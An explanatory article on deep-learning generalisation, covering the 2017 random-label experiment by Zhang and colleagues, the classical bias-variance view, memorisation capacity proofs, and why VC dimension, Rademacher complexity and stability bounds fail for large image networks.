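# Why large image classifiers generalise although they can fit random labels

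## Overfitting and generalisation before 2017

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely, including accidental patterns, that it does worse on new data. For decades textbooks treated a perfect match to the training data as a warning sign and advised keeping a model small relative to its data. Yet large neural networks that classify images often have many more adjustable numbers than training images, can fit those images perfectly, and still classify new images well. The problem became famous in 2017 with a result showing that these networks can even fit randomly assigned labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, still describe the success of such networks as a topic of heated debate among computer scientists and statisticians.

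### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A colour image is stored as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue. A neural network turns that list into a label through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. Once the architecture is fixed, the weights determine the classifier.

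Training is the search for a good setting. It starts from random weights and uses images with known labels. A loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit those labels: the loss is large when the right label gets a low score, and close to zero when the right label wins by a wide margin. The gradient g of the loss contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

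w (new) = w (old) − η · g

Here η, the step size, is a small positive number. The method is "stochastic" because it computes g on a small random batch, perhaps a hundred images, instead of the whole training set, so each step needs little computation and is slightly erratic. Training uses only the images in the training set, and after many passes through them the loss on them can come very close to zero.

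CIFAR-10 is one of two data sets that recur in the experiments. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it, and Krizhevsky describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square. The training and test images are each split equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

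The full ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million images, but "ImageNet" in this literature usually means the subset that the organisers of an annual competition fixed in 2012. This subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 images for validation (tuning and comparing models) and 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers collected candidate images from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

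Training error is the share of training images that a classifier gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new images from the same source, and the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. The size of the gap does not show how accurate a classifier is. On CIFAR-10, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time on both training and new images, so it has no gap. A network with 0% training error and 50% test error has a gap of 50 points, yet it is right five times as often as random guessing on new images. The literature can obscure this distinction because it uses "generalization error" for both quantities. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the 2017 result, uses the phrase for the gap, while other writers use it for test error.

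### The U-shaped curve

Six data points are enough to illustrate the textbook argument against flexible models. Suppose the true relation is y = x, and measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are alternately half a unit too high and half a unit too low, giving 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The best-fitting straight line misses every point slightly. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, enough to pass through all six points, so its training error is zero. But fitting the measurement errors exactly makes it swing widely elsewhere. At x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line predicts about 5.7 and the polynomial predicts −25.5. The polynomial is also inaccurate between the measured points, giving −0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5.

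A line can also underfit, meaning that it is too simple to capture the true relation. If that relation were a wave, both training and test error would stay high. The capacity of a class of models is how flexibly it can fit data. For classifiers, this means how many different labellings of a data set the class can fit.

Statisticians describe the two dangers as bias and variance. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions scatter around their own average from one training set to the next. When error means squared distance from the truth, the expected test error splits exactly:

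expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

The straight line has low variance, because a new set of measurements would barely move it, while the polynomial would change shape completely. On the classical view, added capacity lowers bias and raises variance. Plotted against capacity, training error then falls steadily to zero, while test error traces a U. It falls at first as the model becomes able to express the real pattern, reaches a lowest point, and climbs as the model begins to fit accidents. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, describe the classical aim as finding the "sweet spot" at the bottom. They also quote the lesson that a standard textbook drew from the curve: a model that makes no mistakes on its training data has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". (Their own paper is better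 known for a second fall in test error, far to the right of the U.)

Good evidence supports the curve for many methods, including smoothing splines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction, which labels a new case by the most similar old ones. For neural networks, the evidence was thin from the start. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) re-examines the 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues that brought the trade-off to the attention of neural network researchers. Geman's group wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Their nearest-neighbour experiments on handwritten digits produced a clear U-shaped curve. In their neural network experiments, however, variance decreased with size among the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and early stopping. Neal also points out that error being a sum of bias and variance does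 not imply that one must rise when the other falls.

The U-shaped curve nonetheless guided practice, and the simplest way to stay on its left side was to limit the number of weights. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) calculated that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs as many training examples as its number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. For 90% accuracy that means about ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested from experience. By this rule, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would support a network of about 5,000 weights. Baum and Haussler also gave theoretical support to methods that set as many weights as possible to zero and remove idle units.

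The alternative was to keep a large network and add explicit regularisation to limit overfitting. Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, so SGD keeps them small unless larger weights fit the data much better. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. Both methods fit the training data less closely, with the aim of lowering test error.

### Signs that counting weights was not enough

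Practitioners trained networks on fewer examples than the ten-to-one rule required, and the networks still generalised. In 1994 Turmon and Fine's *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks* noted that existing estimates of the data a network needs were "higher by orders of magnitude than practice indicates". The mismatch widened as networks grew. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) was overparameterised, meaning that it had more weights than training examples. It had 60 million weights and about 1.3 million training images, or more than 45 weights per image. Its top choice of label was wrong on 39.7% of test images, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes would be wrong on 99.9%. Under Baum and Haussler's rule, reaching that error rate would have required about 150 million images. The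 comparison is rough because they derived the rule for networks with a yes-or-no output, but constants and logarithmic factors are unlikely to account for a hundredfold shortfall. Krizhevsky's group also used regularisation to reduce overfitting, so their result alone could not show whether the network generalised because of it.

One possible answer was that researchers had been counting the wrong thing. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, argued that the size of the weights matters more than their number. He considered two-layer networks of sigmoid units, which squash their sums smoothly into a fixed range, and supposed that the absolute values of the weights at each unit add up to at most A. With n inputs and m training examples, he proved that the probability of misclassifying a new example is no more than an error estimate from the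 training set plus a term of the order of

A³ · √((log n) / m)

with some logarithmic factors left out. The number of units and the number of weights do not appear. A network could have far more weights than examples and keep the same guarantee, provided the weights at each unit stayed small.

The error estimate is stricter than ordinary training error. In the shorter conference version, *For valid generalization*, Bartlett counts a training example as correct only if the output falls on the right side of zero by a clear margin. Without that condition the theorem could not hold, because shrinking the output weights would reduce A without changing any classification. Bartlett's intuition for the result is that a sigmoid unit with small weights works in the nearly linear middle part of its range, so a network of such units behaves much like a linear model, however many units it has. The result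 gave a justification for weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

The theorem has serious limits as an explanation of why large image networks generalise. Doubling A multiplies the extra term by eight, and offsetting that increase takes 64 times as many examples. For deeper networks the exponent on A grows with the number of layers, from 3 at two layers to 15 at five. With as many inputs and training examples as CIFAR-10 has (3,072 and 50,000), the two-layer term drops below 1 only if A is less than about 4.3, even before the missing factors are included. Above that the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues add that the bound does not apply to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which had largely replaced sigmoids in image classifiers. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise.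 Bartlett's theorem also assumes that the network's weights are already small, and does not explain why training should find such a network when it isn't explicitly set up to keep weights small.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested that question in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after shrinking every image to 100 pixels. They used SGD without weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) or any other explicit regularisation, and varied only the number of hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error, although such a network has only about 3,500 weights for 50,000 training images. Test error kept falling as more units were added, and it did not rise even when the networks had more weights than training examples. On the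 classical account it should have risen, because the extra units could only add variance.

Neyshabur and colleagues ruled out the possibility that larger networks had lower test error only because they could better express a complicated true labelling rule. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and then relabelled every training and test image to match its output. A network of that size could now represent the correct labels perfectly, so larger ones had no advantage in expression. Test error still kept falling as networks grew past the size at which training error reached zero. When 5% of the labels were replaced with random ones to encourage overfitting, there was no significant overfitting, and larger networks still had lower test error. In a separate run with the original labels, adding weight decay lowered test error slightly and did not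 change the trend.

These experiments were small, with shallow networks and, in the runs with altered labels, only 2,000 training images. The results were still hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of weights controls overfitting. Neyshabur and colleagues pointed out that, for a large network, the great majority of weight settings with zero training error would do terribly on new images, yet training finds one that generalises. They proposed that the optimisation itself favours solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights in something like Bartlett's sense, and called this preference implicit regularisation. They said they did not know what the relevant kind of complexity was. They also could not attribute the effect to the randomness of SGD, since a different optimiser that used the whole training set at every step gave almost identical results.

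By the time Zhang and colleagues began their experiments, low training error and a modest number of weights had both failed as tests of whether a network would generalise. They opened their paper with the remaining question of what distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that do not.

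## The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs whose labels they had drawn at random. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, with the same settings that make them good classifiers of real data. This is surprising because random labels follow no rule, so one would expect training to stall, or at least slow down badly.

### The design

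The method comes from statistics, where a randomisation test deliberately destroys a relationship in the data to find out what a result looks like without it. Zhang and colleagues kept each network's architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size, which the researcher fixes before training) and changed only the data. They used six versions:

- True labels: the original images and labels.
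- Partly corrupted labels: each label has a probability p of giving way to a class drawn at random.
- Random labels: a random class for every image.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for every training and test image.
- Random pixels: a different random rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian noise: random numbers in place of the image, with the mean and variance of the original data.

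The random labels stay fixed throughout training, so a network can fit an image of a horse labelled "truck" by memorising its label. On CIFAR-10, a random label is correct one time in ten, so a corruption level of p makes a fraction 0.9p of all labels wrong.

The altered images retain progressively less of the original structure. Shuffled pixels keep all the information in a photograph but separate neighbouring pixels. This should hurt convolutional networks, because they apply small filters to patches of adjacent pixels. Random pixels preserve only the mix of colour values in each image, and Gaussian noise preserves nothing of the photograph.

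For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues cropped each image to its central 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers, and trained four main networks. Two were convolutional: a small version of Inception, which runs filters of different sizes side by side, and a small version of AlexNet (Krizhevsky et al., 2012). The other two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All four used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The step size started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others and shrank by 5% after each pass through the training data. Unless otherwise noted, the randomised versions used no weight decay, dropout or other explicit regularisation. On ImageNet, they trained the full-sized Inception V3.

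### What the networks fitted

The accuracies below (100% minus the error) come from CIFAR-10 runs without explicit regularisation or data augmentation. The last column gives the same network's test accuracy after training on true labels.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
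| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

The small Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about as well as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, it classified 85.75% of them correctly. The generalisation gap was about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, although the architecture, number of weights and optimiser were the same and training error was zero in both cases. AlexNet and the smaller perceptron missed about 90 and 330 of the random labels respectively.

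On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, leaving about 61,000 training images unfitted. Its accuracy on held-out images was 0.11%, about what guessing achieves. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the random labels. They thought tuning would probably produce a perfect fit, but did not show this. Even with dropout and weight decay on, the network fitted about 90% of the random labels.

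Random labels slowed training only by what Zhang and colleagues call "a small constant factor". *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Most of the delay came at the start, when the loss stayed high for a while. Once the loss began to fall, it fell quickly, with the schedule of step sizes unchanged.

The networks also reached zero training error on the shuffled and random images. Networks trained on random pixels or Gaussian noise even began to converge sooner than those trained on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs do. Two pictures of brown horses have similar pixel values, so a network that must call one a frog and the other a ship has to find some small difference between them, whereas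 two noise images differ almost everywhere.

The networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of label corruption, while test error rose steadily with the level until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At p = 0.5, 45% of the training labels were wrong and the network reproduced every one of them, but its test error was still below 90%. It learned the signal that remained in the labels and fitted the noise as well. If fitting noise ruined a model's predictions on new data, as the textbook account holds, test error should have risen far more abruptly.

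### A network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that for any n distinct points in d dimensions and any n target values, there is a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights whose output at each point exactly equals its target.

The proof constructs the network. It has n hidden units, and all of them compute the same weighted sum a·z of the input z. Each unit subtracts its own threshold b and applies the ReLU, and the output adds up the results with weights w:

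c(z) = w₁ · max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·z − bₙ, 0)

The vector a contributes d weights, the thresholds contribute n and the output weights another n, which makes 2n + d.

We first choose a so that the n points give n different sums. Such an a always exists, because two distinct points give the same sum only if a is perpendicular to the line between them, and the perpendicular directions for finitely many pairs cannot fill the whole space. The sums place the points along a line, and we number the points so that their sums increase, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.

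Next, we place one threshold just before each position, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The unit with threshold b₁ is active at every point, the unit with threshold b₂ is active at every point except x₁, and so on, up to the last unit, which is active only at xₙ.

The output weights then follow one at a time. At x₁ only one unit is active, so w₁ must equal y₁ / (x₁ − b₁), where y₁ is the target. At x₂ the contribution of w₁ is already fixed, and w₂ makes up whatever is missing. Each later point brings in exactly one new unit with a positive input, so there is always a weight that corrects the output there, and the correction cannot disturb earlier points because the new unit is silent at them. In the language of linear algebra, the matrix with entries max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0) is lower triangular with a positive diagonal, so it has an inverse and the equations have a solution for any targets.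 ∎

Suppose the projected points are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels 1, −1 and 1. The three equations are:

0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16

The network gives the right answer at all three points, but its output varies wildly elsewhere. The output is −4 at 2.5, halfway between a point labelled −1 and a point labelled 1, and 11 at 4. Like the degree-five polynomial through six noisy measurements, the network fits every point it was given but gives no reason to trust its predictions.

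For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, n is 50,000 and d is 2,352, so 2n + d is 102,352. The small Inception has 1,649,402 weights, about 16 times as many. The network in the theorem outputs one number per image, which is enough if the ten classes are coded as ten numbers. A version with a separate output for each class needs ten sets of output weights, which brings the total to 552,352, about a third of the Inception's.

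This arithmetic makes the random-label result less mysterious, but it slightly overstates the theorem's strength. The count is low because all the hidden units share the vector a. An ordinary two-layer network gives each hidden unit its own input weights, and with 50,000 hidden units and 2,352 inputs it would have more than 117 million of them. The construction also needs one hidden unit for each of the n training examples, although Zhang and colleagues show that a deeper, narrower network can use k layers of roughly n/k units each.

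2n + d is not a minimum for networks in general either. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) includes a proof that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can memorise N examples with roughly N^(1−ε) weights if each weight can hold roughly N^ε bits, for any ε from 0 to ½. At ε = ½, under suitable conditions on the inputs and ignoring logarithmic factors, 50,000 examples would need only a few hundred weights of a few hundred bits each. Because fewer weights can suffice if each holds more bits, the number of weights alone does not determine how much a network can memorise.

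### Representing a fit and finding one

The theorem could not have replaced the experiment. It concerns a specially constructed network with one hidden unit per training image, whereas the single-hidden-layer perceptron in the experiment had 512 units for 50,000 images. Having more than 2n + d weights does not prove that an Inception network can represent every labelling. Even where a perfect fit exists, SGD may not find it. The proof solves for the output weights directly, while SGD can get stuck where no small step lowers the loss but the network still misclassifies many images.

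The random-label experiment tests which classifiers SGD can reach, as well as which ones a large network can represent. If SGD could reach only a small, well-behaved set of classifiers, the old theory might apply to that set and explain why large networks generalise. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) informally defines effective capacity as the size of the set of models that the learning procedure can reach, given its optimiser, its computing budget and any regularisation. SGD fitted arbitrary labels perfectly in a few times the normal training period, so this set was large enough to allow memorising the whole of CIFAR-10.

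With weight decay at its default strength, the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels, although it had fitted 99.82% of them without weight decay. Weights that fit the labels therefore existed, but training with weight decay did not reach them. The other three networks still fitted more than 99% of the labels with weight decay.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how much data a network can fit through training. They trained each network on a small sample and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, started again from scratch on a larger sample, continuing until it failed. After a failure, they tried three more random starts. To check that training had settled, they required a tiny gradient, a stable loss and no direction in which the loss curved downwards. Most runs used a synthetic set of 20 million ImageNet-like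 pictures in ten classes, because ordinary data sets are too small to reach the limit of what a large network can fit.

The networks perfectly fitted significantly fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights. Convolutional networks fitted more images per weight than perceptrons or vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence), even when the labels were random. A linear model, by contrast, can fit at least as many examples as it has weights. So the common belief that a network can fit about one example per weight is a better description of what might be possible than of what SGD achieves. The finding is consistent with the 2017 result because the networks in that experiment had between 24 and 35 weights per image, enough to fit the labels even if most of the weights were wasted.

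### Reception and the 2021 version

The paper by Zhang and colleagues won one of three best paper awards at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations. A blogger noted that May that it had attracted more comments than any other submission to the conference. Jason Hartford's slides on the paper quote the conference's meta-review, which calls the work "groundbreaking" and reports scores of 10, 9 and 10. The slides also include a critical comment from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who found the results "completely unsurprising" and was shocked that a reviewer thought otherwise.

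People disagree about whether the findings were surprising largely because they have different results in mind. Researchers had known for decades that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, and a model with 30 parameters per example ought to be able to fit whatever it is given, so the existence of a fit was no surprise. It was much harder to predict that SGD would find one with so little delay, using settings chosen for real photographs. The LessWrong retrospective likewise treats the theorem as extraneous because the experiments are so strong. The post describes its own title as an exaggeration, but still identifies the paper as the one that destroyed the optimism of 2016 about explaining deep learning with the usual bounds.

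In March 2021, *Communications of the ACM* republished the paper with "(Still)" added to the title. The experiments and their numbers are the same, but Zhang and colleagues added the definition of effective capacity and a comparison with the perceptron, an algorithm Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. The perceptron is an early form of SGD. It learns a linear function by going through the data one example at a time and adjusting the function's coefficients whenever it gets an example wrong. By the 1960s there were theorems on how well it generalises, provided that some linear function labels all the data correctly. Zhang and colleagues see modern practice as strikingly similar, except that networks stack many non-linear layers, for which the old theorems no longer hold.

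Zhang and colleagues also added a short survey of research from the four years in between. Other researchers had responded with tighter bounds on test error, studies of the implicit regularisation that training algorithms provide, and work on models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. Many had built their own experiments around the randomisation test. Zhang and colleagues judged that a full mathematical account remained a challenge. They dropped one sentence from the original conclusion, saying that nobody had yet discovered a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple.

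### Later repetitions

Later experiments have reproduced the main result and added detail. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, random labels and random pixels, and counted how many times a network had to see each image before it reached 95% training accuracy. For their standard network, the count closely followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. For all 50,000 images, the fitted curves give about 12 passes for true labels, 36 for random labels and 31 for random pixels. The threefold slowdown with random labels and the small advantage of random pixels over random labels agree with the 2017 experiment.

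An odd consequence of the formula is that networks needed fewer passes per image when there were more images to memorise. The number fell from about 59 passes for 3,125 randomly labelled images to 36 for 50,000. If a network stored each label separately, adding images with unrelated labels should not help. A larger training set also means more SGD steps per pass, but with random labels the decline persisted when Attri and Guth raised the batch size and step size to keep the number of steps constant. With random pixels, the decline disappeared under this change, and the networks failed to fit the larger sets completely within 100 passes. Attri and Guth ran each setting once and do not establish what causes the decline.

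*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a related effect. Transformers that had been trained to memorise random binary sequences needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones, and large models could do it after a single presentation.

Part of the explanation for images may be that a network can still learn something useful from them when their labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some set-ups the network learned the second set faster than a fresh network did, whether the new labels were real or random. The advantage survived after they rescaled the weights to their original overall size, so the change in size alone could not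 explain it. They traced some of the advantage to the first layer, whose weights had lined up with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. A network can learn these regularities from the images alone. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, however, the earlier training slowed the network down. This explanation also cannot account for the results with random pixels, which have no such regularities.

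Attri and Guth disagree with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues about how much network capacity is needed to fit noise images. Shwartz-Ziv's group found that both perceptrons and convolutional networks could fit more examples when Gaussian noise replaced the photographs, which is consistent with the idea that noise images are easy to tell apart. Attri and Guth found that random pixels needed the widest networks of all. The difference may arise because they stopped training at 100 passes and saw unstable training on random pixels, whereas Shwartz-Ziv's group counted a failure only after training had settled.

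In a variant of the experiment, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with true labels and added a layer trained to predict a fixed random label for each image. Errors on the random labels adjusted only this layer. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly from the features the network had formed for its real task. The same layer failed when they attached it to an untrained network, so training on true labels had produced features specific enough to identify individual images.

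In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), GPT-style transformers stored between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so an image classifier that stored labels at the same rate would hold roughly one CIFAR-10 label per weight and need about 47,000 weights for the whole training set. The image networks that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained fitted considerably fewer than one label per weight. The small Inception had 35 times as many weights as this rough estimate requires.

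## Capacity: what the experiment rules out

In statistical learning theory, guarantees on test error depend on how flexible a class of classifiers is, or on how much a training algorithm depends on any single example. Zhang and colleagues argued that the random-label experiment rules out three standard measures of these properties as explanations of why large image networks generalise: VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. The argument is sound for those three, but it does not apply to measures that depend on the trained weights, dozens of which researchers have proposed and tested since 2017.

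### Three classical measures

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that answer "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points, no interval can contain the outer two and miss the middle one. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, every classifier in a class of VC dimension D has a generalisation gap of at most the order of √(D/n).

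Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits random labels on average. Write the two possible outputs of a classifier h as +1 and −1, and draw a random sign σᵢ for each data point xᵢ by tossing a fair coin. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H on the points x₁, …, xₙ is

R(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) · (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

where E is the average over all coin tosses. The quantity inside the brackets is 1 if the best classifier matches every sign and 0 if it matches half of them. Suppose there are two points and H contains only "always +1" and "always −1". One of the two matches perfectly when the tosses agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise each matches one sign out of two, so R(H) = 1/2. The class of intervals can match any pair of signs, so its complexity on two points is 1. On 50,000 points the complexity of the two constant classifiers falls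 to about 0.004, while a class that can match every sequence of signs stays at 1.

A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one example in any training set changes the loss on any other example by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β. An algorithm that predicts the average of n training values between 0 and 1 is very stable, because one replacement moves the average by at most 1/n. Nearest-neighbour classification is unstable, because replacing the training example closest to a test point can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so β is 1 however large the training set is.

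### The argument with numbers

Zhang and colleagues point out that the definition of Rademacher complexity closely resembles their experiment. Their argument against it, and against VC dimension, has four steps:

1. Both measures depend on the class of classifiers and at most on the images. They do not depend on the true labels.
2. The class of functions that a large image network can compute includes near-perfect fits to random labels.
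3. Both measures are therefore close to their maximum for that class.
4. The guarantees that follow from them are vacuous, with true labels as well as with random ones.

A standard theorem makes this concrete. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, state it with its constants: with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

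test error ≤ training error + 2 · R(loss) + 3 · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R(loss) is the Rademacher complexity of the classifiers' losses (0 for a clearly right answer, 1 for a wrong one) instead of their outputs. For 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.02. A class that can fit any labels can also produce any pattern of right and wrong answers. The best choice is then a classifier that is wrong exactly where the coin gave +1. That is half of the examples on average, so R(loss) is 1/2. With zero training error the theorem gives

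test error ≤ 0 + 2 · ½ + 0.02 = 1.02

or at most 102%. The small Inception network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 14.25%. To guarantee even 20%, R(loss) would have to be no more than 0.09. For a two-class problem, that describes a class whose best member matches on average only 59% of random labels. The networks in the experiment matched more than 99% of random labels drawn from ten classes.

Stability needs a separate argument because it is a property of the training algorithm, not of the class of models. Uniform stability is measured by β, the most that replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any example. Zhang and colleagues point out that β is defined over every possible training set, so it is the same for true and random labels. Training on random CIFAR-10 labels leaves a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy. Since β is an upper limit on the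 expected gap, it must be at least about 0.9, and for true labels it therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing among ten classes. Two of the group, Hardt and Recht, had earlier worked with Yoram Singer on a stability bound for SGD that grows with the number of training steps. In 2017 the group called that analysis rather pessimistic for networks, since it allows only a very few passes over the data. Weaker definitions of stability do take the data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap directly, and researchers had found it hard to use.

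### How much follows

The measures ignore the true labels by definition. The experiment tried only a few random labellings, while Rademacher complexity averages over all of them, but this difference matters little. Changing one of the 50,000 random signs alters the best achievable match by at most 2/50,000, so by a standard concentration inequality, a single random draw is within 0.02 of the average with probability above 99.9%. VC dimension is a stricter test because it requires the networks to produce every labelling of some set of points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class that can produce more than half of all labellings of n points can produce every labelling of some n/2 of them. If the networks can fit most random labellings, their VC dimension D is therefore at least about 25,000, and √(D/n) is at least 0.7 before any constants.

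The premise depends on which class one means. Zhang and colleagues make an exception for bounds that further restrict the network, and their small AlexNet did not converge on random labels with weight decay. For that network and training procedure, the experiment does not show that the reachable class is rich enough to make the measures vacuous.

A vacuous guarantee also predicts nothing, since an upper limit of 102% on test error is compatible with an error of 14% or 90%. A large VC dimension implies that learning will fail for some source of data. Photographs with random labels are such a source, but photographs with true labels need not be. The theorems above work by uniform convergence, which means they limit the largest difference between training and test error over a whole class of classifiers, so the limit holds for whichever one training picks. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep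 Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable on every source of data, but may still not explain why one algorithm does well on one source. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that large image networks generalise because they can express few labellings, but it does not refute the theorems.

The argument also does not rule out explanations based on quantities computed from the trained network, such as the size of its weights or the confidence of its answers, because these can differ between training on true and on random labels. In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues used this to test any proposed measure by computing it after training on the natural data and again after training on the randomised data. If the two values agree, it "could not possibly be a good measure of generalization". A good measure must pass this test, but passing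 is little evidence that a measure explains generalisation. Training time passes, for example, because random labels take somewhat longer to fit, but it is not a plausible explanation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that random labels change the data set artificially, so a measure that distinguishes these cases may still fail to distinguish between networks that people train in practice.

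### Margins and norms

The first prominent candidate came from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky within months. The margin of a training example is the score of its correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, provided the non-linear functions stretch nothing themselves, as with ReLUs. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small confidence term, the theorem is

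test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + order of ‖X‖ · C / (γ · n)

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared sizes of the training images, and C is the "spectral complexity" of a network with L layers:

C = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum, over the units in that layer, of the Euclidean distance between each unit's vector of incoming weights and a fixed reference, such as zero. The number of weights appears only inside logarithms. As in Bartlett's 1998 theorem, the margin prevents rescaling the output weights from improving the guarantee.

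Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD and no regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels, so the bound was higher where the generalisation gap was larger. The normalised margins also stabilised during training while the weights kept growing. On these results, the measure meets the 2021 standard.

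Normalised margins give a less clear result on other data. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes, and its margins with true labels were about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett's group regard this as consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing from the random labels. They also used the theorem to compare margin distributions and did not offer it as a numerical guarantee.

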